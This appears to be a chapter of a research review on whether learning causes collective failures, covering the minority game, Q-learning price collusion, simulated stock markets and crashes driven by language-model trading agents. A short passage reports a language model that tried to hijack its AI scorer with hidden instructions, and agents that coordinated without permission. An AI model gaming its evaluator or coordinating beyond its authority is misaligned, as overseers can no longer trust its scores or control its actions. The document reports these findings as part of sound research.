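Challet and Zhang's *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* simplified the bar problem. An odd number of players, N, each choose side A or B, and everyone on the less crowded side wins a point. All players see which side won in each of the last m rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible record of those m results. With m = 2 there are four possible records (AA, AB, BA and BB), so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies. With m = 3 there are 256.

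Each player draws a few strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game. After each round, every strategy that would have picked the winning side gets a point, whether or not the player used it. The player then uses the strategy with the most points.

Players who toss coins provide a natural benchmark. Count 1 for each player who picks side A and 0 for each who picks side B. Each count differs from its average of 1/2 by exactly 1/2, so its variance is 1/4. Because the players choose independently, their variances add up, and the variance of the number on side A is

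N × 1/4 = N/4

For 101 players, the variance in attendance is 25.25, so attendance typically differs from an even split by about five. On average, 46.5 players win each round. The best possible result is a split of 50 to 51 every round, which gives a variance of 0.25 and 50 winners.

Fixed strategies can produce that best result. If 50 players always choose A and 51 always choose B, the split is as even as possible every time, although the same 51 players always lose. If all 101 players use the same table, nobody ever wins. If each player has one table, drawn at random, the variance is N/4 on average, the same as for coin flips. Players with one random table are a better control than coin flips because they use the same information as the adaptive players but never switch strategies.

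### Where adaptation beats coin flips

Adaptive players can do better or worse than players who choose by coin flip. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated 101 players with two strategies each. When players had a short memory, attendance varied far more than with coin flips. It varied least with a memory of six rounds, where the players clearly did better than coin flips. With longer memories, the results slowly approached those of coin flips.

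Savit and colleagues found that the variance per player depends almost entirely on the ratio of possible records to players, 2^m/N. The variance is lowest at a ratio of about 0.5. *Percolation and depinning transitions in cut-and-paste models of adaptation* reports that adaptive players start to beat coin flips at a ratio of about 0.21, and that players below it "would be better off not adapting".

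| Memory m | Ratio for 101 players | Result | Ratio for 1,001 players | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | Worse than coin flips | 0.02 | Worse |
| 5 | 0.32 | Better | 0.03 | Worse |
| 6 | 0.63 | Best | 0.06 | Worse |
| 8 | 2.5 | Better | 0.26 | Better |
| 9 | 5.1 | Slightly better | 0.51 | Best |

A memory of six rounds is ideal when there are 101 players but worse than guessing when there are 1,001, even though each player works the same way in both cases.

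Players with short memories do badly because they learn the same lesson at the same time. Suppose the record AAB appears for the first time. The players split roughly evenly, and A happens to win. Every strategy that chooses A after AAB gains a point. When AAB next appears, a player will tend to choose A if either of their two strategies does. The chance that neither does is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so about 75% of the players choose A and lose. The strategies that choose B then gain a point, which cancels the earlier advantage, and the cycle starts again. Short memories allow few possible records, so each one comes up often and the players keep crowding onto the losing side.

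Learning helps cause this failure, since players who never switched strategies would not produce the 75% crowds. Similarly, Challet and Zhang found in simulations that players with more strategies to choose from generally did worse, and that those who switched more often tended to win less. They suggested that players could avoid some of this harm by switching only when another strategy was well ahead.

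However, learning is not sufficient for the failure. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna replaced the real record with an invented one, drawn at random each round and shown to every player, and the results stayed the same. When he gave each player a different invented record, the results matched those of players choosing by coin flip. The players scored and switched their strategies in both versions, so they needed shared information to move together, even if it was false.

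*Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* later qualified this result, showing that games with real and invented records differ when the ratio is below about 0.2. Cavagna's finding is therefore weakest in roughly the range where adaptive players do worse than players who flip coins.

### A different way to learn

The results also depend on the learning method. In *Optimal coordination of resources*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2023) had 101 players use Q-learning, which IBM's researchers had used for prices. Each player saw the exact attendance in the last round and learned the value of each choice following that attendance. A setting called temperature determined how often players tried the choice that seemed worse. If the two choices have values of 1.0 and 0.9, a player picks the better one 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but only about 50% of the time at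 a temperature of 10.

At temperatures between about 0.012 and 0.24, the players reached the perfect split of 50 to 51. At very low temperatures, they got stuck in repeating patterns that were about as wasteful as coin flips. At 0.5 they did worse than coin flips, and at very high temperatures they were effectively flipping coins.

The same learning algorithm in the same game can therefore produce the best possible result or one worse than guessing. Researchers who ran a substitution test only at a temperature of 0.5 would conclude that learning caused the failure, while those who ran it only at 0.1 would conclude that learning prevented it. The Q-learners also know the exact attendance, while Challet and Zhang's players know only which side won, so comparing the two sets of results does not isolate the effect of the learning method.

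### One learning seller among fixed traders

In *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*, Dicks and Gebbie (2022) added a learner to a simulated stock market of rule-based traders. Some traders bought when the price was below their own fixed estimate of the share's value and sold when it was above. Others traded on price trends, and 30 high-frequency traders supplied standing offers. The researchers adjusted the model to resemble a day of real trading in Johannesburg.

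The learner had to sell a block of shares equal to about 3%, 6% or 12% of a normal day's volume. It started with a plan to sell the block in 430 equal portions, and used Q-learning to adjust the size of each portion to the time left, the shares left, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the size of the best offer to buy. It practised over 1,000 simulated days.

Most statistical properties of the market, including the frequency of extreme price moves and the clustering of volatile periods, stayed about the same when the learner joined. The clearest change was in the Hurst exponent, which measures whether price moves tend to continue or reverse. It fell when the learner had a larger block to sell, meaning that prices reversed more often. Larger blocks also caused more liquidity crashes, in which a sale used up all the offers to buy.

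These changes do not show an effect of learning, because the comparison market had no such seller. Any program that sold 12% of the day's volume might have had a similar effect. The obvious control would be a seller that kept to the 430 equal portions.

Comparing the learning agent's early and late days is more informative, because the agent chose at random at first. For the larger blocks, the Hurst exponent was already low early in training and fell only slightly later. This suggests that the sale itself mattered more than what the agent learned, although random selling is a different control from steady selling.

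### Replacing traders in a market of learners

Lussange, Bourgeois-Gironde and colleagues (2019), in *Stock price formation*, simulated a market of 500 traders who all learned both to forecast prices and to trade on their forecasts. When the researchers replaced over half of these traders with ones who acted at random, crashes, defined as price drops of more than 20%, almost disappeared.

The experiment changed both learning and trading volume, so the apparent effect of learning may be due to volume. The random traders traded much more, and higher volume can make a market more stable by providing more offers to buy.

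Lussange and colleagues also replaced learners with traders who copied the latest order of whoever was richest at the time. This rule is fixed too, yet it greatly increased the number of crashes. As at El Farol, the effect of removing learners depended on what replaced them.

One experiment came closer to isolating the effect of learning by changing only how fast the traders learned. Their information and possible actions stayed the same. When every trader learned faster, ordinary volatility changed little but crashes became much more common. This is some of the better evidence that learning can make a collective failure more frequent, but it does not show when the harm arose. The traders practiced for 1,000 time steps before the measurements began. Faster learners may have finished practice with worse policies, or they may have reacted too strongly to each other afterwards. Freezing their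 policies after practice would separate the two explanations.

### What a decisive test would need

None of these comparisons holds everything except learning constant. The table lists how far each one meets four requirements for doing so.

| Comparison | Same information | Equal skill alone | Learned together | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners and networks (Altmann and colleagues) | No | Roughly | No | Coin layouts |
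| Level 3 and level 4 (Johnson) | Yes | Not measured | Yes | Capacity |
| Coin flips and adaptive players (Savit and colleagues) | No | Yes, in a random crowd | Yes | Memory, number of players |
| Random and learning traders (Lussange and colleagues) | No | Not measured | Yes | Share of random traders |

The doorway world would be a good place for a better comparison, because it is small and the failure is easy to recognise. The planners and networks should receive the same observations, with the other agent's position given to both or to neither.

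They should also cross an empty doorway with the same success rate and in a similar number of steps. A network that often gets lost on its own will cause jams for reasons that have nothing to do with the other agent.

The experimenter should train some networks separately and others together, then test both groups with their policies frozen and again while they continue to learn. If only the separately trained networks jam, the cause is that they never met during training. If networks jam only while they are still learning, the cause is the learning itself. The experimenter should also test the networks that trained together with unfamiliar partners. Two networks may have learned that the left one waits, which would not help if each later met a partner that had learned the same role.

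The fixed side needs more than one rule. It should include a planner that ignores the other agent and one that gives way.

Finally, the experimenter should vary the interaction structure by adding a second door, staggering the arrivals, delaying the observations or adding more robots. In the minority game, adaptive players do better than they would by choosing with coin flips when the population is 101, but worse when it is 1,001. A test with only two robots and one door could miss such a reversal.

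## Which collective failures depend on learning?

Researchers have already run much of this test on pricing programs. They trained programs in pairs, gave them new partners, and measured prices with learning switched on and off. The results are the best evidence that learning can cause a collective failure that nobody wrote into a rule, although researchers still dispute what the programs learn.

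### Two programs that learn to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues started the debate with an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated two competing sellers whose prices are set by programs. Each product costs 1 to supply, and the products differ slightly, so the more expensive seller keeps some customers. In every round, both programs choose from the same 15 prices, between about 1.43 and 1.97. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47, and a cartel would charge about 1.93.

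The programs use Q-learning, as some of IBM's did. Each keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two sellers might have charged in the last round and a column for every price it could charge next. That makes 225 rows and 3,375 numbers. Each number, Q, estimates how much profit a price will bring, now and later. After each round the program corrects one number:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next row)

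The learning rate α is 0.15, and δ, the weight on future profit, is 0.95. If the old Q is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the highest Q in the next row is 6, the new Q is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15.

At first the programs mostly set prices at random. The chance of a random price drops to 67% after 100,000 rounds and to 2% after a million. When a program doesn't choose at random, it charges the price with the highest Q in the current row. A run ends once neither program's highest-Q prices have changed for 100,000 rounds.

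To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues calculated how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards the cartel level:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ is the competitive profit (about 0.223 a round) and πᴹ is the cartel profit (about 0.337). Over 1,000 runs Δ averaged 85%, which is a profit of about 0.320. It stayed between 70% and 90% as the learning rate and the amount of experimentation varied. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

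Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in defining collusion as a scheme of reward and punishment, in which a seller keeps its price high because a cut would provoke a costly reaction. By this definition, high prices alone are not collusion. To test for such a scheme, they let the programs settle, forced one of them to cut its price for a single round, and then let it follow its own strategy again. The other program lowered its price in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the original cut. In more than 95% of cases, the seller forced to cut its price lost more than it gained.

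When the programs had no memory of past prices, or gave little weight to future profit, they priced close to the competitive level. This is consistent with the threat of retaliation keeping prices up. Nobody had instructed the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

### Is the reaction a punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of the same kind and then switched learning off. Prices were again high, about 67% of the way from the competitive price to the cartel price. The rival again reacted to a forced price cut, and prices returned to their old pattern in 98% of pairs. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the cartel level, the rival lowered its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, although a cartel would have little reason to punish a member for charging the cartel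 price. Epivent and Lambin had already noticed this reaction to a price increase.

Two frozen programs always respond to the same pair of prices in the same way, so each pair of prices leads to a definite next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 cases, all 225 starting pairs eventually led to the same fixed pair or cycle, so prices in those cases would return to their old pattern after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen much the same in their own runs and took it as a sign that cooperation restarts reliably. They also pointed out that after a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before recovering, as they might if they were punishing the cut. This is evidence against a smooth return to the old prices, but a path through a table of 225 entries can pass through low prices without either program having learned a threat.

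Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-round price cut loses money in 92% of pairs. They then calculated the most profitable plan against each frozen partner, allowing for further price changes as the partner reacted. This plan earned, on average, 17.5% more than the program's own policy. The advantage was still 10.4% in five pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stricter test of stability. So the partner's reaction makes a one-round cut unprofitable but would not stop a seller that planned ahead. Prices stay high because neither program tries a better plan once experimentation has ended.

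This seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that both programs were making their best response in about half of the runs. Both findings can be true if, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think, the earlier check covered only one-time price changes, after which the seller went back to its old policy.

Both teams also gave the programs new partners.

| Partners | Learning after training | Result |
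|---|---|---|
| Trained together | Off | Prices 67% of the way to the cartel level |
| Trained separately | Off | Prices 13% of the way |
| Trained separately | On | Profit gain falls from 85% to about 20%, then largely recovers |

The recovery took less than a tenth as long as the original training. This test comes closer to isolating learning than most of the substitution tests so far, because the programs and the market stay the same. The high prices first arose when the programs learned together. When a frozen program was paired with an unfamiliar one, little of the effect of its training remained, but further learning with the new partner brought the high prices back.

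### Programs that never find out

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes traced high prices to how the programs update their estimates of each price's value. Suppose ten customers buy from the cheaper of two sellers, and each unit costs $6 to supply. One program once tried $9 when its rival was charging $8, and it sold nothing, so its estimate for $9 is low. Both sellers now charge $10, split the customers and earn $20 each. The program would earn $30 at $9, but a standard Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged, so the estimate for $9 stays low until it tries that price again.

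The program could instead work out after every round what each of its prices would have earned. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Asker and colleagues found that when programs that ignore future profit update this way, prices fall to the competitive level. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) similarly attributes the high prices to statistical mistakes that arise when a seller sees only what the price it charged earned.

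In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved that Q-learners can get stuck in this way. Suppose every number in both tables starts at zero, and by chance both programs charge the same high price in every round of the experimental phase. No other price ever gets a value above zero, so both keep charging this one when experimentation ends. The minimum probability they calculated for getting stuck covers only this one history, so it doesn't tell us how common the problem is. The same can happen at the competitive price, so luck during experimentation can decide which price the sellers end up with. Chica and colleagues also found that some tables produce strategies that punish a price cut, so the two explanations can both be right for different runs.

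Learning only from one's own profit is not enough to cause high prices. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested bandit algorithms, which learn only from the profit on the price they charged. Most of them reached the competitive price or came close. The main exception was UCB, which picks the price with the most optimistic profit estimate. Two identical copies tend to try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns what undercutting would earn. When Bichler and colleagues mixed different algorithms, prices quickly became competitive.

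### Sellers that ignore each other's prices

A seller can also misjudge its customers. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales and leave competitors out. In one of their examples, each of two sellers without costs sells

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × other seller's price

The competitive price is 1.56 and the cartel price is 2.08. If the two prices have tended to rise and fall together, each seller will have lost few customers when it raised its price, because the other seller raised its price too. It concludes that customers care less about price than they do. If the other price has risen by r, on average, for every increase of 1 in a seller's own price, and this holds for both sellers, then both settle at

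2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4 × r)

This is the competitive price when r is 0, 1.79 when r is 0.5, and the cartel price when r is 1. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that prices can become correlated in this way even if the sellers experiment independently.

Wu and Zeevi consider these high prices fragile. When both sellers reduced their experiments on the same schedule, most simulated runs ended above the competitive price. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered near the competitive level. The seller that experimented more also responded better to its rival's prices, so each has a reason to experiment more than the other. If both keep experimenting at a constant rate, prices become competitive.

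A seller that takes competitors' prices into account earns more than one that does not, and if every seller does so, prices are competitive. Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring competitors is not a dependable way to keep prices high. Their argument assumes that sellers can see each other's prices and will choose the more profitable method. A small shop that rents its pricing software and never reviews it may neither see competitors' prices nor switch to a more profitable method.

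### High prices without threats or mistakes

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can arise without a threat or anyone making an error. The explanations so far depend on one or the other.

Two sellers have no costs and can charge up to 1. All customers buy from the cheaper one, so competition should push prices almost to zero. The first seller uses a no-regret learner, which over time does at least as well as the best single price in hindsight. The second seller picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and never reacts to the first seller's prices, so it cannot make threats.

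If the learner charges p, it is the cheaper seller with probability 1 − p and earns on average

p × (1 − p)

The learner's average earnings are highest at p = 1/2, where it earns 1/4, so it ends up charging about 1/2 almost all the time. A price near zero would win nearly every customer but earn almost nothing. The random seller makes the sale whenever it draws a price below 1/2, which earns it 1/8 on average. Customers therefore pay an average of 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

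The second seller may prefer a better strategy than random prices. Suppose it earns c per round. It must then charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds, since otherwise it could not average c even if it made every sale. The learner could have charged c/2 throughout and earned at least

1/2 × c/2 × c/2 = c²/8

where the first 1/2 allows for rounds in which the sellers tie and share the customers. A no-regret learner does about as well as this or better, so it benefits from the high prices too. The guaranteed amounts are small. With c at 1/8, for example, c²/8 is only 0.002. But when Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best fixed distribution of prices for the second seller, customers paid about 0.74 on average.

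They also proved that this can be an equilibrium. The equilibrium requires a stricter kind of learner, one that would not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. The second seller can do almost no better against this learner than draw its prices from a suitable fixed distribution, and the learner can gain almost nothing against that distribution by changing its algorithm. Customers then pay close to the monopoly price even though both sellers are optimising and neither makes threats.

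Under Harrington's definition this is not collusion. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition may need to cover such cases. Bichler and colleagues already use a broader one, which requires only that learning programs keep prices high without anyone having designed them to. The broader definition fits the harm to customers better, but it also covers programs that are merely bad at learning, and it is not entirely clear whether it covers a seller whose random prices follow a rule that a person wrote. Harrington's definition is more useful for deciding whether a program is enforcing anything, but a law based on it would miss much of the harm.

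In this model, prices become competitive if both sellers use common kinds of no-regret learner. Replacing one learner with a seller that draws its prices from a fixed distribution raises prices. If a planner that knows this distribution replaced the other learner, it would charge 1/2 from the first round. The high prices therefore do not require either seller to learn. They come from one seller's commitment to a pricing policy, much as with Brown and MacKay's fast programs.

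### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change prices more often and react faster to competitors.

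Margins rose at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors, but not at adopters without competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. If the software had only helped stations to estimate demand, those without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that the software affected competition.

The increase did not appear until about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. Assad and colleagues read the delay as a sign that they had gradually learned not to undercut each other. A fixed rule would normally affect prices soon after installation.

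However, they did not observe the algorithms. Managers or software vendors may have adjusted fixed rules over the year, which would look the same from outside. Calvano and colleagues' programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle at typical settings, which is about eight years at one round every five minutes. Learning could therefore explain the German delay only if the programs learned much faster or had done most of their training beforehand. The study is better evidence that margins rise when competing stations both use pricing software than that learning causes the rise.

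### Selection, new abilities and adaptation

Learning may matter more when agents can do more than set prices. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Lewis Hammond and colleagues argue that advanced agents, partly because they adapt to one another, pose risks that simpler technologies do not.

Selection pressure, one of their risk factors, determines which traits spread through a population of agents. Training applies this pressure by strengthening whatever scores well. If agents score well by beating others, training may favour aggression or deception. Developers and users also apply it when they keep the programs that perform well and drop the rest. This second kind can act on programs with fixed rules, as when IBM's simulated sellers all had reason to choose the undercutting program.

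Training can also give agents abilities that make new failures possible. Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model on 120 documents that described how to manipulate other models with hidden instructions. They asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When they told it that another model would score the reviews, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases, and sometimes got a score of 1,000 on a scale of 0 to 10. It never tried this when they said a person would score the reviews. Nobody had asked it to manipulate the scorer, and a scoring program without language skills could not have been fooled in this way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a security test had coordinated without permission. This coordination also relied on capabilities the agents had gained in training.

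Hammond and colleagues' argument about adaptation is weaker. They are right that when agents adapt, their strategies change along with their actions, which creates more opportunities for feedback loops, cycles and chaos. But their main example is the flash crash of 2010, and there is little evidence that any trading program adapted that afternoon. Traffic can also become chaotic without any learning.

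Hammond and colleagues are more tentative about emergent agency, in which a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has. For example, separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals might together develop dangerous compounds. They call this speculative and knew of no case among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. Their best example of a group ability is a swarm of simple robots, inspired by termites, that built large structures without central control. This suggests that a group can gain an ability from how its members interact, even if none of them learns much.

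### Sorting the failures

Learning can create a failure, make it worse, leave it unchanged or remove it. The table sorts the clearest cases.

| Effect of learning | Failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Creates | High prices between Q-learners trained as a pair | Prices fall close to the competitive level when frozen programs meet new partners |
| Creates | A language model's attempts to hijack its scorer | Nobody instructed it to, and it used a method described in its training documents |
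| Worsens | Crashes in Lussange and colleagues' simulated market | Much more common when every trader learned faster |
| Worsens | Crowding in the minority game with short memories | Adaptive players do worse than coin flips |
| Leaves unchanged | Two robots blocking a doorway | Planners jam as well as separately trained networks |
| Leaves unchanged | Chaotic route choice | A fixed formula produces the same traffic |
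| Removes | Uneven splits in the minority game | Q-learners reach the best possible split at moderate temperatures |
| Removes | The network congestion of 1986 | Senders that adjusted their rate to lost data relieved it |

The same game can appear under more than one heading because the effect of learning depends on the learning method and its settings. The heading also depends on what learning is compared with. Learning raised the prices of Calvano and colleagues' sellers above the level of ordinary competition, but fixed rules can keep prices just as high. Johnson's capacity experiment is not listed because its adaptive agents had less information than the fixed ones, so it could belong under several headings.

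The failures also differ in whether they continue after learning stops. The crowds in the minority game would disperse if players stopped switching strategies. But switching off the Q-learning sellers' learning leaves prices high for as long as the same two programs compete, because their policies have already stopped changing.

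## Are language-model agents learning when they fail together?

Unlike the Q-learning sellers, a deployed language model usually keeps the same weights from one decision to the next. Its behaviour can still change, because the text it receives changes.

### What changes when the weights do not

A language-model agent gets its job and a description of the current situation from its prompt. The conversation history records what the agent has done and seen so far. Many agents also have a stored memory, such as a file they write to and read later. A trading agent might read in its prompt that it manages 300 shares, in its history that it bought them an hour ago, and in its memory that it lost money last week by selling on a rumour.

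Small changes to this text can have large effects. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents arithmetic problems and a place to store notes. Two agents each had half of one problem. In one run, the first could work out that the digits of 861298 add up to 34, but it needed the second agent's digit sum, 39, to report the product of the two sums. No prompt mentioned other agents.

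When the two agents in a pair shared a store, both gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment. When each agent had a private store, no pair succeeded. Removing one sentence from the prompt, which told agents to check their workspace again before submitting, reduced the number of runs in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's notes from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50.

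### Is in-context adaptation learning?

There is a good case that an agent is learning when it loses money on a rumour, writes itself a note and ignores the next rumour, because its behaviour has changed in response to experience. Someone watching its trades could not tell whether a note or new weights had caused the change. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists in-context learning beside retraining as a way for agents to update their policies.

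Their paper also supports the view that these agents are not learning, because it defines a policy as a map from an agent's whole history to probabilities over its next action. By that definition, a model with frozen weights has the same policy throughout, and a longer history is only a new input, like the away responder's list of people it has answered.

The convention adopted earlier for stored information treats some kinds of text differently from others. A record of recent prices is a stored fact, so it counts as part of what the agent observes. A note such as "ignore unsourced headlines", written after a loss, works like a stored number that feedback adjusts, because it changes which action the agent prefers. An agent that writes itself such notes is learning in the sense that matters here, even though its weights stay the same. The term "in-context adaptation" covers both cases, so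 applying it to an agent does not establish whether the agent learns.

An experiment can test whether a group failure depends on this adaptation. The experimenter asks the model many times what it would do in each of a range of situations and records how often it gives each answer. Simple programs then replace the live model and act with those probabilities. If the group still fails just as often, the failure does not require anything beyond the recorded probabilities.

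The table has to leave out the history for this to work. A table with a row for every possible history would reproduce a frozen model exactly, so a match would be guaranteed and therefore uninformative. Running the live model once with its memory and once with the memory erased before each decision also helps, because the difference between the runs measures what the memory contributes.

### A market of language-model traders

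In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) made a table of this kind for three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They showed each model 108 market snapshots, three times each, and asked whether it would buy, sell or hold. The snapshots combined three stocks with nine recent price changes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. The model owned 300 shares, either just bought or held at a 3% loss. Half of the snapshots included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

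DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the report, Luna never traded; DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen by 6% and its shares were already at a loss; and Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just bought its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

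The researchers then put up to 800 simulated agents into a market for one share worth $100. Each agent looked up its situation in the table and chose an action at random according to the measured probabilities. For a price change between two tested values, the simulation used a probability between the two measured ones.

The price follows a simple rule every second:

change in price = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

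In calm conditions λ is $0.0004 per share, so an agent that sells 300 shares at once lowers the price by 12 cents. When the price has been volatile over the past minute, λ rises to as much as five times that, and the same order can lower the price by 60 cents. This imitates how buyers become scarce in a real crash. The only steady source of demand is a group of value traders, who buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

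These numbers can be used to estimate how far a steady seller pushes the price down. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second. The price should fall from $100 until value traders buy 200 a second, which happens at $97.50, a fall of 2.5%. The simulated fall was 2.6%. Selling 220,000 shares in five minutes should lower the price by about 9.2%. The simulated fall was also 9.2%, similar to the crash of May 2010.

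Each agent decides once every 240 seconds, and the agents' decisions are staggered. Wang and Saxena chose this interval because TradingAgents, a popular open-source system in which several language-model roles discuss each trade, took over four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration.

### Crashes without an attacker

In the first experiments, nobody tried to deceive the agents. They reacted to the fall in price as the larger sell program ran. The 9.2% fall grew to 13.8% with 200 DeepSeek agents in the market, 17.3% with 400, and 23.7% with 800. This was amplifying feedback: the falling price led DeepSeek agents to sell, and their sales lowered the price for the others.

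Agents that made decisions more often made the crash worse. When the agents decided every 240 seconds, many of their orders arrived when the large seller had nearly finished. With 400 agents, the price fell by 24.6% when they decided every 120 seconds and by 35.9% when they decided every 60 seconds. The faster agents sold while the large seller was still selling, and they had more chances to react to one another.

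DeepSeek agents could also turn an otherwise harmless sale into a crash, which Wang and Saxena define as a price fall of at least 5%. The smaller sell program lowered the price by only 2.6% on its own, but it caused a crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% of runs with 300.

Luna agents made neither fall deeper, because Luna did not trade on price changes alone. The market, the number of agents and their timing were the same, so the difference came from how the models responded. The exact figures for DeepSeek are less certain, since each entry in its table is based on nine answers. When the researchers redrew those answers at random, 400 agents usually deepened the larger fall to between 15.8% and 18.1%.

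### One false headline

In another set of runs, an attacker published the false report about the company's accounts. The report reached 14 in 15 agents on average. The market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300 or more. Results for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of these.

In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, nothing happened for four minutes, because the agents were still working out their decisions. Then the orders arrived, and the price dropped to about $91 before value traders brought it back up.

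Wang and Saxena then replaced the fixed table with the live model, Luna. For ten minutes after the headline, Luna made every decision, in 10,003 separate calls, using prices that the agents' own sales had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all five runs with 400 agents, the same counts as with the fixed table.

This is a substitution test, which most of the trading and pricing studies lacked. It shows that a program with a fixed list of responses is enough to produce the headline crash. But there were only ten runs, and nine crashes in ten are consistent with a true crash rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

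The test also provides limited evidence about adaptation, because each call to the live model was separate and Luna could not remember its earlier decisions or learn from their results. The match shows that the table was a good substitute for a model without memory. An agent with a memory might learn to distrust headlines after one bad sale, or to sell sooner next time, but the researchers tested neither possibility. They also ran the live check only for Luna after the headline, so the evidence that DeepSeek agents deepened crashes without an attacker comes only from the table.

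### Timing, order size and thin demand

The 400 agents together own 120,000 shares, as many as the smaller program sells over ten minutes. The program lowers the price by 2.6%, while the agents lower it by 9.6% after the headline. Part of the difference arises because the agents sell faster. If those who saw the report spread their sales evenly over four minutes, they would sell about 470 shares a second and push the price down by nearly $6. Most of the rest must come from whole positions being sold in uneven bursts while λ is rising.

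Wang and Saxena changed these conditions one at a time. The table shows the share of headline runs that crashed and the depth of the fall when the larger program sold and 400 DeepSeek agents reacted. The first row differs slightly from the earlier figure for 200 agents because it comes from fewer runs.

| Change | Headline, 200 agents | Headline, 400 agents | Fall with the larger program |
|---|---|---|---|
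| None | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Each agent has its own interval, from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Each sale split into two orders | 13–17% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| λ stays constant | 0% | 100% | 13.4% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 8.6% |

Giving agents different intervals helped most after the headline, because it spread their orders over ten minutes. But 600 such agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Splitting orders also raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash, but crashes could still happen.

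Diversity protects a market only if the agents differ in the response that causes the failure. Mixing models made almost no difference after the headline, because all three models sell on bad news. It helped more when the larger program sold, because a third of the agents in the mix were Luna agents, which ignored the price.

### Trading halts and stop-loss orders

American exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. In the simulation, the band was 5% either side of the five-minute average, and trading would pause after the price spent 15 seconds at the edge. Trading never paused in 300 main runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders took four minutes to arrive, so the average fell along with the price.

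Two other controls worked better. One froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute, without consulting the model. The other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of its position's value. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | After the headline | Smaller program | Larger program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
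| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Loss limit that stops the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The order freeze can also halt agents unnecessarily. In an hour without any shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the agents' own trades sometimes moved the price enough to trigger it.

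A stop-loss order, which sells the shares once the loss reaches 3%, had the opposite effect from a limit that only stops the agent. It caused the price to fall by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Forced sales set off more forced sales, as in the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025. The model plays no part in a stop-loss sale, so this cascade can happen without learning or a language model.

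### What came from training

The three models received identical instructions, so the differences between them most likely come from training. DeepSeek's tendency to sell at a loss, Luna's insensitivity to prices, and the tendency of all three to sell after a bad headline were present before the simulation started.

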